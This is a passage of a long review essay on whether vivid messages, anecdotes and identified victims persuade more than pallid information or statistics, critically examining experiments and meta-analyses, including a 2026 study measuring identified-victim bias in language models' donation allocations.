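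A person who worries that a vivid example is misleading the public may therefore be making the same error as an advertiser who expects one to sell a product. Both need evidence that the example changed beliefs or behaviour, not just that people remember it or call it powerful. The 1988 results show that a vivid example can be rated highly persuasive without persuading people any more than a plain one would, so the rating is a poor guide to whether an example persuades people or not. The results don't show that other people are immune to vivid examples.

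### Were the messages vivid enough?

Defenders of the vividness effect could reply that the experiments had barely tested it. Smith and Shaffer attribute this reply to Sherer and Rogers and agree that many of the studies in the 1982 review varied vividness in questionable ways, with some comparing an audiovisual message to a printed one. A film of a man reading out a dull speech is not obviously more vivid than the text. It is also harder to follow in one respect, because viewers usually can't go back over a difficult sentence as readers can.

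Most vividness studies had also omitted a manipulation check, according to a 1990 paper by Bone and Ellen that Smith and Shaffer cite. A manipulation check tests whether the experimenter's change had its intended effect, here by asking participants how vivid they found the message. Without one, an experiment that finds no effect could mean either that vividness doesn't persuade people or that participants found the supposedly vivid version no more vivid than the other.

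Sherer and Rogers (1984), in *The Role of Vivid Information in Fear Appeals and Attitude Change*, tried to give the idea a better test. They had 80 students who drank regularly read about the danger of becoming a problem drinker. They varied emotional interest, concreteness and closeness separately, and questioned the students 48 hours later. Emotionally interesting information affected the students' intentions. This gives some support to the suspicion that earlier studies had neglected the most important part of the definition, though an intention to drink less is not a judgment about one's risk of becoming a problem drinker.

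The 1988 experiments are harder to dismiss as weak. Participants noticed the colourful language, since it led them to rate the message as more persuasive. But Smith and Shaffer point out that even a successful manipulation check does not show that the manipulation was strong enough, because a difference can be large enough to notice and still too small to change anyone's mind. A defender of the claim can always ask for a more vivid message. Supporters therefore need to say in advance how vivid a message must be, because the claim would predict very little if no failure could count against it.

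Later research gives the reply some support. According to Blondé and Girandola, all the experiments in their 2016 analysis had passed manipulation checks, and the average effect was d = 0.31 on attitudes and 0.39 on intentions. Those figures probably overstate the effect of vividness alone. Some of the experiments compared personal testimony with neutral information, which may differ in content as well as style. When an experiment had several degrees of vividness, the analysis used only the two extremes.

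Missing studies are a further problem. Blondé and Girandola left out 30 of the 57 articles that qualified because they could not obtain the full text or the necessary figures. They also excluded experiments whose non-significant results were reported without averages, a rule that removed only experiments that had not found a significant effect. Nobody knows what the 30 missing articles would have shown, but if they had contained as much data as the 27 included and had found no effect on average, the overall effect on attitudes would fall from 0.31 to about 0.15.

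As Smith and Shaffer argue, weak manipulations cannot explain every failure. If vividness generally makes messages more persuasive, a weak manipulation should have a small effect or none, but it should not make a message less persuasive. In experiments with 40 people per group and a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations, a significant result in the wrong direction would occur about once in 2,000 attempts. Even if the manipulation had no effect, such a result would occur only once in 40.

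Frey and Eagly found a reversal and repeated it in a second experiment. If vividness made no difference, two reversals in a row would happen by chance about once in 1,600 attempts. Journals may prefer surprising results, which would make published reversals more common than these odds suggest, but other researchers had found them too. The experiments in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* (1984) supported the idea that the direction of the effect depends on whether the information available to people is favourable. For example, if a description of a holiday resort reminds a reader of a miserable week in the rain, making it more vivid might put them off further.

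## When does a vivid version of the same message persuade more?

Frey and Eagly had expected vivid messages to do better than pallid ones when people were free to ignore both. The recorded messages dealt with private schooling and whether airlines should tell the public about terrorist threats. The vivid versions used colourful language, picturesque examples and provocative metaphors. Some participants knew they should listen carefully, while for others the recording seemed incidental.

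The attentive listeners remembered both versions equally well and found them equally persuasive. The others found the vivid version less persuasive and remembered less of it. Blondé and Girandola put the effect on attitudes at d = −0.46. Frey and Eagly concluded that the colourful parts had kept people from taking in the essential meaning.

### Images that fit the argument

Smith and Shaffer thought the particular images might be the problem. One of the airline arguments was that publicity would give terrorists what they wanted, and the vivid version called the terrorists "these foaming martyrs". Someone who pictures a foaming martyr probably imagines a person willing to kill passengers, and so would want to hear about the threat. Smith and Shaffer therefore proposed that the effect of vividness depends on vividness congruency, the fit between the images a message evokes and the point it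 argues.

In their first experiment, 45 students read a message about the dangers of smoking, drinking and gaining weight. The pallid version gave the arguments plainly. The version with fitting images included the "bone-crushing accidents" quoted earlier, and the version with unfitting images described alcohol as slowing reactions "to a snail's pace". Both phrases are easy to picture, but only the first gives the reader a picture of the danger.

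Smith and Shaffer had checked the images beforehand by asking 23 other people what came to mind. The fitting version evoked an average of 2.8 images that supported the message, compared with 1.0 for the unfitting version. The unfitting version evoked more neutral images but hardly any more that contradicted the message, so "unfitting" in this experiment mostly meant irrelevant.

After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the students wrote down all the arguments they could remember. Those who had read the fitting version recalled an average of 6.46, compared with 4.18 for the unfitting version and 4.17 for the pallid one. The fitting version's advantage over the pallid one is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large, but with only about 15 students in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.7.

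The unfitting images did not reduce recall below the pallid level, although Frey and Eagly's results had suggested they might. Smith and Shaffer suspected that the health arguments were so familiar that almost anyone could list three or four. The unfitting version also left out the claim that poor diet and lack of exercise can lead to heart disease, so its readers had one fewer argument to remember. The omission doesn't affect the comparison between the fitting and pallid versions, which both included the claim.

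The second experiment measured attitudes, because people can remember an argument without accepting it. Smith and Shaffer gave 288 students a message against publicising terrorist threats and varied both its images and the strength of its arguments. One of the weak arguments was that panicking passengers might be sick on the airport carpet. People who think about a message should find strong arguments much more convincing than weak ones, so the size of that difference shows how carefully the students read.

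The unfitting version closely followed Frey and Eagly's, including the foaming martyrs. The fitting version described the people behind the threats as drooling idiots and "zit-faced bozos" looking for an easy thrill. Students had one minute to read the message, then reported their attitudes on nine-point scales, where higher scores meant more agreement.

| Arguments | Pallid | Unfitting images | Fitting images |
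|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5.75 | 5.27 | 6.49 |
| Weak | 3.67 | 4.08 | 3.90 |
| Gap | 2.08 | 1.19 | 2.59 |

Fitting images added 0.74 points to the strong arguments, or about 0.4 standard deviations, but only 0.23 points to the weak ones. This difference suggests that vividness does not simply make any message more convincing. Readers of the fitting version were, if anything, better at telling strong arguments from weak ones, so a vivid message of this kind may lead people to weigh evidence more accurately.

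The gap was reliably larger with fitting images than with unfitting ones, but across all the students neither vivid version differed reliably from the pallid one. The differences were clearer among students who scored low on a questionnaire about how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. These students hardly distinguished strong arguments from weak ones when the images were unfitting, while high scorers distinguished them whatever the images. This contrast is only suggestive, because a direct test of whether the two groups responded differently fell short of statistical significance.

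The results for weak arguments suggest that images that don't fit the message do harm by distracting people. A distracted reader misses both the merits of a good argument and the faults of a bad one, and the weak arguments did slightly better with the foaming martyr than without, although this may be chance. If the martyr had put readers off by frightening them, it should have reduced agreement with strong and weak arguments alike. Distraction would also explain why Frey and Eagly's attentive listeners were unaffected, since they heard about the martyrs too and a frightening image should have frightened them as much as anyone.

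Fit is hard to vary without changing the evidence. A "bozo" who phones in a threat for a thrill is not going to bomb a plane, so readers have a reason to keep the threat quiet, but a "martyr" might well carry it out. Readers who took these descriptions seriously had reason to reach different conclusions, even if they pictured nothing. The bone-crushing accident is a cleaner example because everyone already knows that car accidents break bones.

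According to Blondé and Girandola, Rosanna Guadagno and two colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2011. Vividness is "figural" when it is in the argument itself and "ground" when it is in material beside the point. In a leaflet for smoke alarms, a vivid account of the alarm waking a family would be figural, and one of their wallpaper would be ground. Guadagno and her colleagues proposed that figural vividness helps persuasion and ground vividness distracts from the argument. Blondé and Girandola calculate an overall effect of 0.24 for the experiment, but the margin of error runs from a slight harm to a fairly large benefit.

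### Favourable thoughts and mental effort

Kisielius and Sternthal's "availability-valence hypothesis" holds that vividness can help or harm a message, depending on what it brings to mind. According to Myers, vivid information has more connections with what people already know, so it evokes more thoughts, and their judgment depends on the balance of favourable and unfavourable thoughts.

Suppose someone reads a plain description of a holiday resort and has three favourable thoughts and one unfavourable one. If their judgment is the share of thoughts that are favourable, it is 75%. A vivid description brings four more thoughts to mind. If three of the four are favourable, the share stays at 75% and vividness appears to have no effect. If all four are favourable, it rises to 88%, and if only one is, it falls to 50%. One process can therefore produce all three results that researchers had found.

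This explanation can fit any result after the event, unless researchers know in advance which thoughts a message will evoke. Blondé and Girandola compared experiments and found some support for it. Vividness had a larger effect on attitudes in experiments where participants wrote down more positive thoughts. However, only six experiments supplied the figures, and people may also write positive thoughts because a message has already persuaded them.

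Vividness also increased a message's effect on attitudes more when the topic was positive, such as a product for sale, than when it was negative, such as HIV testing. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations across 26 experiments, but intentions showed no reliable difference. Results from advertising may therefore overstate how much vividness helps a warning persuade.

Keller and Block (1997), in *Vividness Effects*, explained the mixed results by mental effort. They argued that a message persuades best when people give it the amount of effort it requires. Suppose a vivid leaflet on pensions is easier to follow than a pallid one. A reader who only glances will get more from the vivid leaflet. As readers put in more effort, the vivid leaflet becomes more persuasive up to a point and then less so, while the pallid one continues to become more persuasive. A very careful reader might therefore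 find the pallid leaflet more convincing.

Three of their experiments had this pattern. In a fourth, the pallid information was easier to process than the vivid information, and each showed the pattern the other had shown before. Combining results from careful and careless readers could hide such effects completely. Blondé and Girandola give overall effects of −0.08 and −0.17 for two of Keller and Block's comparisons, neither distinguishable from zero.

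Keller and Block's account is consistent with Frey and Eagly's reversal if the metaphors made the recordings harder to follow. But researchers would have to measure difficulty separately from persuasion. Otherwise, they could call the vivid message easy whenever it persuaded inattentive people and hard whenever it failed to.

張's (2024) advertising thesis, *When Vivid Presentations Backfire*, also treats attention as a limited resource. 張 combined moving displays, such as scrolling text, with physical closeness to the viewer. Each can make a message more vivid, but together they could become ineffective and even make it harder for viewers to form mental images. 張 argues that noticing a display and understanding its message draw on the same attention. If so, adding vivid features can eventually make a message less persuasive.

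### People with vivid imaginations

If vivid messages persuade by creating mental pictures, people who form the clearest pictures should be the easiest to sway. Pham, Meyvis and Zhou tested this in four studies in *Beyond the Obvious* (2000). They measured imagery with a questionnaire that asked people to imagine 35 things, such as the sun sinking below the horizon or the feel of sand, and rate how clear each one was.

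In one study, 74 students and university employees chose between two Mediterranean cruises. A travel agency's list of features favoured neither cruise, while vivid comments from earlier passengers favoured one of them. The researchers estimated the weight of each kind of information in participants' choices. For the third of participants least able to picture things in their minds, the comments had a weight of 0.89 and the list had none. For the third most able to do so, the comments had a weight of 0.08 and the list had a weight of 0.92.

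In another study, 83 Belgian students imagined that they had won a holiday and could exchange it for a cruise. A friend's vivid account of the cruise was either glowing or lukewarm. Students with strong mental imagery did not respond more to this difference than the other students did. However, they paid more attention to the brief, dull description of the holiday they already had, and were much more willing to give it up when it was the less attractive of two possible prizes.

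Strong mental imagery did increase the influence of vivid information when no other information was available. In the last study, 107 students read a vivid review of a French restaurant and said whether they would choose it for a romantic dinner. An attractive or unattractive review made the most difference to the choices of students with strong imagery. Pham and colleagues concluded that such people become absorbed in a problem and look for less obvious information if there is any.

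These studies did not compare vivid and pallid versions of the same facts. The passengers' comments and the agency's list contained different information, so the results show who relies on vivid information rather than how much its vividness adds. The cruise study was also small, and the drop in the weight readers gave the comments was not quite significant by the usual standard. But the results make it harder to explain the effect of vivid messages by mental pictures alone. People with strong imagery also tended to enjoy effortful thinking slightly more, and this enjoyment seemed to protect some of Smith and Shaffer's students from distraction.

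### The combined results of 43 experiments

Blondé and Girandola reported average effects of 0.31 on attitudes and 0.39 on intentions, based on a meta-analysis of 43 experiments with 7,575 people that gave more weight to the more precise experiments. The margins of error run from 0.18 to 0.43 for attitudes and from 0.23 to 0.56 for intentions, so chance alone is a poor explanation for either average.

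A few experiments with very large effects account for much of the advantage. When Blondé and Girandola removed these outliers, the averages fell by almost half, to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions, even though the six experiments removed from the attitude analysis had only 9% of its participants. The researchers describe the findings as unchanged because both averages stayed reliably above zero. With an effect of 0.17, about 57% of people who read the vivid message would have a more favourable attitude than the average reader of the pallid one, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect.

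The results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the average effect is a poor guide to what any one vivid message will do. The reported figures imply that the true effect on attitudes varies between experiments with a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the true effects follow a bell curve centered on 0.31, roughly one vivid message in six would persuade people less than its pallid counterpart.

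The experiments that compared a testimonial with neutral information had larger effects on intentions than the rest, but they may have changed more than vividness. Five experiments that measured attitudes came closer to holding the argument fixed by comparing abstract with concrete words, language or messages. Their effects were 0.33, 0.30, 0.26, −0.11 and −0.46. They average about 0.1 when combined by the same general method, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two negative results come from Collins and colleagues' work on the illusion of persuasion and from Frey and Eagly.

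#### Recall and fit

Vividness had larger effects in experiments where people remembered more. For each additional item recalled, the effect was larger by about 0.22 for attitudes and 0.34 for intentions. This fits Nisbett and Ross's idea that vivid information has more influence because it is easier to remember. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from only eight experiments on attitudes and four on intentions, which also differed in their topics, participants and number of items to remember.

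At least one of the recall figures in the analysis seems to come from the wrong experiment. The figure for Smith and Shaffer, an average of 4.94 arguments, is the mean of the three groups that read about smoking, drinking and weight. The effect on attitudes comes from the 288 students who read about airlines, whose memory Smith and Shaffer did not test. The analysis includes only eight experiments, so one mismatch could affect the result.

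Congruency, by contrast, did not predict larger effects, but the test was too weak to refute Smith and Shaffer. Blondé and Girandola gave each experiment a single label, fitting or unfitting, and labelled Smith and Shaffer's as fitting even though it had included both kinds of image. The analysis therefore compared different experiments with one another and left out Smith and Shaffer's comparison between similar students reading about the same topic. Its margin of error for attitudes includes an advantage of up to 0.39 for fitting images. Smith and Shaffer's results imply an advantage of about 0.3, averaged across strong and weak arguments, so the two findings are compatible.

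#### Missing results

A funnel plot is a graph that can reveal whether some results are missing. Each experiment is a point, with its effect on one axis and its precision on the other. Large experiments should cluster near the true effect and small ones scatter evenly on both sides of it, forming a funnel. If researchers or journals tend to leave small, disappointing experiments unpublished, one side of the funnel will be partly empty.

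Suppose the true effect is 0.15 and every experiment has 20 people per group. A result reaches significance only if the measured effect is at least 0.64, more than four times the true effect. If journals print only the significant results, the published average must be far too high, even if every experimenter is honest and careful.

Blondé and Girandola's funnel plots were lopsided for both attitudes and intentions. Of the five attitude experiments with 40 or fewer people, three had effects above 1.1, while the two largest attitude experiments, with 445 and 377 people, had effects of 0.26 and 0.33. Blondé and Girandola judged publication bias unlikely because the Egger test, which checks whether less precise experiments have larger effects, gave p-values above 0.05 (0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions). That conclusion is too strong, because the test often misses bias when there are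 few experiments, and many researchers therefore treat a value below 0.1 as a warning. Lopsided plots can have causes other than publication bias, such as small experiments using more striking materials, but these results don't rule it out.

Blondé and Girandola left out some non-significant results because the articles gave no averages, and those results would be missing even if every study had been published. The average of 0.31 is therefore better read as an upper estimate. The figure of 0.17 without outliers may still be too high, since removing outliers doesn't restore the missing results.

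### From attitudes to forecasts

The meta-analysis covered attitudes and intentions, which can change while judged probability stays the same. Suppose a smoker's dislike of smoking depends on the chance of lung cancer multiplied by how bad the disease seems. The smoker puts the chance at 10% and the badness at 50 points, which gives 5. A photograph of a diseased lung might raise only the badness, to 60, or only the chance, to 12%. The result is 6 either way, so a questionnaire about attitudes can't show whether the smoker's estimate of the probability changed. Blondé and Girandola also counted several related measures as attitudes, including agreement and evaluation. About half of the experiments on attitudes concerned commercial products.

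The experiments by Hales and colleagues come closer to the question of distorted judgment, because participants had to forecast a number. In the first, described earlier, 72 business students received mostly good news about a company. In the vivid version its sales "jumped" and analysts found this very impressive, while in the pallid version sales "increased" and analysts viewed this as positive. A second experiment gave 65 other students mostly bad news, in which earnings either "plunged" or "declined". The researchers assigned each participant to gain from either high or low earnings growth. These were the average forecasts of growth:

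| News | Participant gains from | Vivid wording | Pallid wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | High growth | 6.5% | 6.4% |
| Good | Low growth | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Bad | High growth | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| Bad | Low growth | 3.4% | 2.0% |

Vivid wording mattered mainly when the news was unwelcome. Hales and colleagues suggest that people accept welcome news without much thought but examine unwelcome news closely, so they notice how strongly it is worded. When asked what they remembered of the vivid news, 34% of people given unwelcome news commented on the language unprompted, compared with 21% of those given welcome news.

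The evidence is stronger for bad news than for good. The researchers mostly used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. In a two-sided test, the difference in how the two groups responded to vivid wording has a p-value of about 0.12 for good news and 0.02 for bad news.

The explanation also conflicts with some of the earlier findings. Smith and Shaffer found that vividness mattered mostly to people who dislike effortful thinking, and Frey and Eagly found that it made no difference to attentive listeners. But an experiment by McGill and Anand, described by Blondé and Girandola, supports the explanation. Vivid information had more influence only when people were told to think about it in detail, though the experiment had just 30 participants. The length of the message may explain the conflict. The investors read short news items and could take as long as they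 liked, so they could easily consider both the facts and the wording. Smith and Shaffer's students had one minute for a whole argument, and Frey and Eagly's listeners could not go back over a recording. None of these experiments varied the length of the message, so they can't show whether that is the reason.

Participants could look up the size of the rise in the company's accounts for the previous eight quarters, so they did not have to infer it from a word like "jumped", which might reasonably suggest a larger rise than "increased". They also knew that analysts' growth forecasts averaged 3.9%. With pallid wording, participants who received unwelcome news made forecasts within one percentage point of that average. With vivid wording, their forecasts were 6.3% when the news was good and 1.7% when it was bad, each more than two points off if the analysts' average is a fair standard. Both experiments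 used the same company, accounts and quarter, so these two forecasts could not both have been close to the truth.

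## Do stories about individuals outweigh statistics?

An experimenter can change "declined" to "plunged" without changing the facts about a company's earnings, but replacing a statistic with a story changes which facts readers get. Suppose one leaflet puts the risk of a rash from a drug at 3%, and another describes a patient whose rash spread over her face, kept her awake for a week and then cleared up without treatment. Readers of the second leaflet don't learn how likely a rash is, but they do learn what one can be like. If the story puts more people off the drug, they may not be making a mistake, because they may have expected a rash to be milder before they read it.

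*Involved but Inaccurate*, by Freling, Saini and Yang, cites the stricter view that people should ideally ignore an anecdote when a statistic contradicts it, because the statistic comes from a larger sample. This is good advice when the statistic is sound and both concern the same quantity, such as how often the rash occurs. It doesn't apply to the patient's report of pain or lost sleep, which the 3% figure doesn't measure.

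### Averages across many experiments

The earliest reviews reached different conclusions. In the 19 studies that Baesler and Burgoon counted in 1994, anecdotes were more persuasive in 13, statistics in two, and neither in four, according to *The Relative Persuasiveness Of Anecdotal, Statistical, Causal And Expert Evidence* (2002). In 1997 Allen and Preiss averaged the results of 15 studies and found a small advantage for statistics. The two reviews covered different studies, but counting and averaging can give different answers even for the same studies. If anecdotes were more persuasive by 0.1 standard deviations in 13 studies and statistics were more persuasive by a full standard deviation in two, the average would slightly favour statistics.

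A more recent meta-analysis of 65 comparisons, with 13,113 participants, found almost no difference in persuasiveness between stories and statistics. The correlation between the type of evidence and persuasion was 0.016, equivalent to a d of about 0.03. The margin of error excludes an average advantage of more than about 0.09 for either type.

Stories change people's minds. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, measured the effect of exposure to a story without requiring a comparison with statistics. The correlation was 0.17 (d of about 0.35) for beliefs, across 37 studies with 7,376 people, and 0.19 (d of about 0.39) for attitudes, across 40 studies with 7,132 people. The near tie between stories and statistics therefore suggests that statistics also persuade people, about as much as stories do. Giving the two similar weight may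 still be a sign of poor judgment, since a large survey usually deserves much more weight than one story.

News reports often illustrate an issue with a few people, such as three laid-off workers in an article on unemployment. Communication researchers call these people exemplars. In 2019, Bigsby and colleagues pooled 26 studies with 5,480 participants and found that messages with exemplars were more persuasive, with an average effect of 0.26. Stories seem to do better here than in studies that compare them directly with statistics, but only some of the comparison messages gave base rates. Others simply lacked an exemplar, so an exemplar may have been extra evidence instead of a substitute for a number.

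### Beliefs, intentions and emotional stakes

An average near zero can hide differences between outcomes. Zebregs and colleagues (2015), in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, analysed outcomes separately and found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. The researchers suggest that statistics, beliefs and attitudes mainly involve thinking, while stories and intentions have more to do with feeling. Another possibility is that a story puts people off a drug by making a side effect seem worse, without making it seem more likely.

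This result fits poorly with the idea that stories distort judgments of probability, since those judgments are beliefs. But *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories about environmental problems increased both perceived risk and people's intention to act. Perceived risk is an ambiguous measure, because people may report a greater risk when they are more worried, even if they don't think the event is more likely. Choi and colleagues also found that statistics had more effect on attitudes when they were local. A local figure is more vivid by Nisbett and Ross's definition, but it is also more relevant to the reader.

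Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, combined 61 papers and found that anecdotes had more influence than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, for instance because the threat was severe, the issue concerned health or the decision affected them personally. Statistics had more influence when people were less engaged. A review that mixed both kinds of study could easily find no difference on average.

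Studies of severe threats differ from studies of mild ones in many ways, so Freling, Saini and Yang tested the idea directly. They asked 293 people to choose car insurance for a long trip abroad. Customer satisfaction ratings favoured one policy, and a colleague's experience favoured the other. The researchers made some participants care more about the decision by making them feel vulnerable to the event they were insuring against, and made others care more without increasing this feeling. People who felt vulnerable relied more on the colleague's experience, while those who only cared more about the decision relied more on the ratings. A second study found the same pattern with a different choice, and its results suggested that emotional engagement was responsible.

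Freling, Saini and Yang regard this as an error, because a person's chance of catching the disease doesn't change which of two drugs works better. The argument is less convincing for insurance. Many satisfied customers may never have made a claim, so their ratings are weak evidence of how the insurer treats people who do. A driver who expects an accident could reasonably give more weight to the experience of a colleague who has had one. The drug example avoids this problem if the anecdote and the statistic both concern how well the drugs work.

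### When the story adds no information

Line, Jaramillo and colleagues (2024), in *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, tested an anecdote that added almost no information to the statistics. They told participants about an invented trial with 1,000 patients, in which vitamin B-12 injections were 87.3% effective against chronic headaches. Some participants also read about Jamie, a patient in the trial who had no side effects but whose headaches continued after her injection and left her unable to play with her daughter. Participants who understand that the injections failed for 127 patients already know there are people like Jamie, so her story should not change their estimate of the success rate.

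In the first experiment, with 431 participants, people who read that Jamie's injection hadn't worked thought the injections were less effective than did people who saw only the trial result. They were also less willing to try the injections or give them to a child. When Jamie's injection had worked, adding her story to the statistic made no clear difference. *When and why do people act on flawed science* reports a similar result. People who read about a classroom intervention rated the evidence at 3.29 for persuasiveness when it came with an anecdote and 2.93 when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

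Another group read only about Jamie's success and were then about as favourable to the injections as people who saw the trial result for all 1,000 patients. They seem to have given one patient as much weight as a thousand, but they knew that Jamie's doctor had recommended the trial and, as Line and colleagues acknowledge, they could reasonably have assumed that other patients had similar results.

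People may also have misread "87.3% effective" as meaning that everyone's headaches improve by 87%, in which case Jamie's complete lack of improvement would be new information. Line and colleagues removed this ambiguity in a second experiment by stating that the injections worked for 87.3% of patients and failed for 12.7%. Jamie's case still made the injections seem less effective, although it no longer reliably affected people's willingness to try them. Adding a patient whose injection had worked did not consistently offset the effect of Jamie's case.

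Participants may also have assumed that the researchers would not mention Jamie unless her case was important. Line and colleagues reply that people should then have responded to her success as well as her failure, but this reply is not decisive. When a treatment works for 87% of patients, one more success is unremarkable, so readers looking for the point of the story are more likely to find it in a failure. Even so, readers who conclude that the failure is important have been misled, since the trial result already included it.

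### Pictures of the statistics

If people give anecdotes too much weight because numbers are hard to grasp, presenting the numbers more clearly should help. *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions* (Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel, 2005) tested this with prospective jurors in Philadelphia and travellers at Detroit's airport. Participants imagined they had angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. They chose between bypass surgery, which cured 75% of patients, and balloon angioplasty, a less invasive procedure that cured 50%.

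Participants also read anecdotes from patients. For some, the proportion of anecdotes describing a success matched the cure rates. For others, half the anecdotes about each treatment described a success, which made surgery look no better than angioplasty. Some participants learned the cure rates from text alone, while others also took a quiz and saw a pictograph, a grid of 100 small figures in which colour marked the patients who were cured. The table gives the percentage who chose surgery in the first study.

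| Presentation of the cure rates | Anecdotes matched the rates | Anecdotes did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 41% | 20% |
| Pictograph and quiz | 38% | 44% |

Either treatment can be a reasonable choice, since a patient may prefer a gentler procedure with a lower cure rate. But both groups saw the same cure rates, so a different mix of anecdotes should not have halved the number who chose surgery. Among people given the pictograph and quiz, the mix made no reliable difference. The reported test results imply roughly 140 people in each group, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

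Matching the anecdotes to the statistics may not solve the problem. In an earlier survey about the same two treatments, which Ubel ran with other colleagues, 58% of people who read no anecdotes chose surgery. Only 37% chose it after reading anecdotes whose mix matched the cure rates, and 34% after reading anecdotes whose mix didn't. The matched anecdotes therefore changed people's choices almost as much as the unmatched ones. Perhaps any account of a failed operation puts people off surgery. But the anecdotes may also have given readers a better idea of what each treatment involved, so 58% isn't necessarily the right figure.

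In Fagerlin and colleagues' second study, a quiz about the trade-off between the treatments had no effect, while a pictograph raised the proportion choosing surgery from 27% to 40%. This increase alone doesn't show that the pictograph weakened the anecdotes' influence, because it may only have made surgery's higher cure rate clearer. That would have led more people to choose surgery even if nobody had read an anecdote.

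Line and colleagues could tell these explanations apart in an experiment with 1,539 people. Some saw the B-12 results as a grid of figures representing patients, some read about Jamie's failure, some got both and some got neither. When both appeared, a circle around one figure showed that Jamie was among the patients in the results. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the grid raised belief in the injections by 1.02 and the story lowered it by 1.49. The grid therefore offset about two-thirds of the story's effect, but the story lowered belief by the same amount whether or not people saw the grid.

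The two experiments may disagree because they used different anecdotes. Fagerlin and colleagues gave people several successes and failures, and readers could mistake the proportion of successes for a guide to the cure rates. A picture of the true rates corrects that mistake. Jamie is a single patient whose injections failed, and people who have just read that the injections work for 87.3% of patients are unlikely to conclude from her story that they never work. Her story may instead make them think more about failure, and a grid that shows the failures in a different colour does not prevent that.

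In a further experiment, Line and colleagues gave 1,408 people real medical leaflets about epidurals, hormonal contraceptive coils and tests for human papillomavirus. Unfavourable anecdotes placed before the leaflets, some from online forums, lowered ratings of effectiveness by only 0.18 on the model's scale, with a margin of error that reached zero, and lowered willingness to use or recommend the treatments by 0.22. Pictures had little effect. A long leaflet between the story and the decision may weaken the story's effect, but this experiment also changed the treatments and the anecdotes, so the reason is unclear. The anecdotes also described side effects, which gave readers some reason to be less willing.

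### One victim or many

Charities face a similar choice between describing one person and giving a number. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to care more about, or give more to, one described victim than victims presented as a number. In the best-known demonstration, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) asked some people to help Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and showed them her photograph. Others read statistics about food shortages that affected millions. People gave substantially more to Rokia, according to Raiyan (2026) in *Narrative over Numbers*.

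Small, Loewenstein and Slovic describe the bias as inconsistent caring. It differs from a mistaken belief because a donor can know exactly how many people are hungry and still give more to Rokia. It is also unclear whether donors give too much to Rokia or too little to the statistical victims. When the researchers taught participants about the effect, the participants gave less to Rokia and no more to the statistical victims. Encouraging people to think analytically had the same result. Both interventions made people more consistent but less generous overall.

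Vividness is only one possible reason that people respond more strongly to identified victims than to statistics. People are more sensitive to proportions than to absolute numbers of lives, so ten deaths in a village seem worse than ten deaths in a country. Rokia is the only person in her appeal, so a donation could help everyone in it, while the same donation would help only a tiny fraction of the people in an appeal for millions. Identified victims are also often already in danger, whereas a safety measure protects people who might never have been harmed.

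In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) point out that identifying a victim usually also provides information about the person, and donors may respond to that information. To try to isolate the effect of identification, they compared victims who had already been selected with victims who had yet to be selected, and gave no personal details about either. People cared more about the victims who had already been selected, and no photograph or moving story could have caused the difference.

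Later research has cast doubt on the size of the effect and even its existence. Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results in 2016 and found an average effect of about d = 0.10. At that size, about 54% of people who saw an identified victim would give more than the average person who didn't. The effect was reliable mainly in appeals for a single victim, such as a photographed child in poverty. Maier and colleagues (2023) reanalysed this literature and found signs of publication bias.

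They also ran a preregistered replication of the Rokia experiment with hypothetical donations. They found no effect, according to the replication record kept by FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research. The margin of error excludes a d above about 0.11, so the result is hard to reconcile with a large effect but just compatible with Lee and Feeley's average. People may respond differently when they are giving away real money.

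In 2005 Kogut and Ritov reported that identifying a victim increased donations when there was one victim, but not when there were eight. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated one of the 2005 experiments with 2,003 Americans and found no evidence that people were more willing to help a single identified victim than a single unidentified one, a result FORRT also records. There is more support for the related idea that generosity declines as the number of victims grows, which could happen even if nobody knew the victims' names. *Helping one or helping many*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 people, found less help for larger groups.

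### Do language models favour identified victims?

Raiyan tested whether language models have the same preference. These models learn from large amounts of human writing, including charity appeals built around individuals. In ten experiments, Raiyan collected 51,955 responses from 16 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several versions of Meta's LLaMA 3. Each model played an evaluator for a philanthropic organisation, read about a crisis and allocated between $0 and $5 in whole dollars. It then rated its distress and empathy on a questionnaire designed for people. Raiyan treats these ratings as outputs that may help predict the allocations, without assuming that the models feel anything.

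The average effect was 0.22, about twice Lee and Feeley's figure for people, but the models differed widely. The effect reached 1.56 among models trained to follow instructions. It reversed in models specialised for reasoning, reaching −0.85, so those models gave more to the statistical victims. Raiyan labels only one of the 16 models, DeepSeek-R1, as a reasoning model, so there is little basis for generalising about the type. Raiyan also notes that models with and without instruction training differ in other ways, so the training may not be the cause.

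Comparing these effect sizes with human ones is risky because d depends on how much the answers vary. If identification raises the average allocation by 30 cents and people's allocations have a standard deviation of $2, d is 0.15. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time might have a standard deviation of only 30 cents, and the same 30-cent increase would then give a d of 1. Repeating a question thousands of times also gives a precise estimate of how those 16 models behave, but the sample is still only 16 models.

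Asking the models to reason step by step increased the effect from 0.15 to 0.41, perhaps because a model can use the extra steps to elaborate on the victim's story. In Small, Loewenstein and Slovic's experiments, by contrast, analytic thinking had reduced people's donations to Rokia. The models reliably lost their preference for identified victims only when Raiyan told them to reason as utilitarians, who judge an action by how much good it does in total.

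## Do vivid cases gain influence as time passes?

Most vividness experiments measure people's views within minutes of giving them the information. If vivid information has more influence because it stays in memory, as Nisbett and Ross proposed, these experiments could miss much of the effect.

### Guacamole on a white rug

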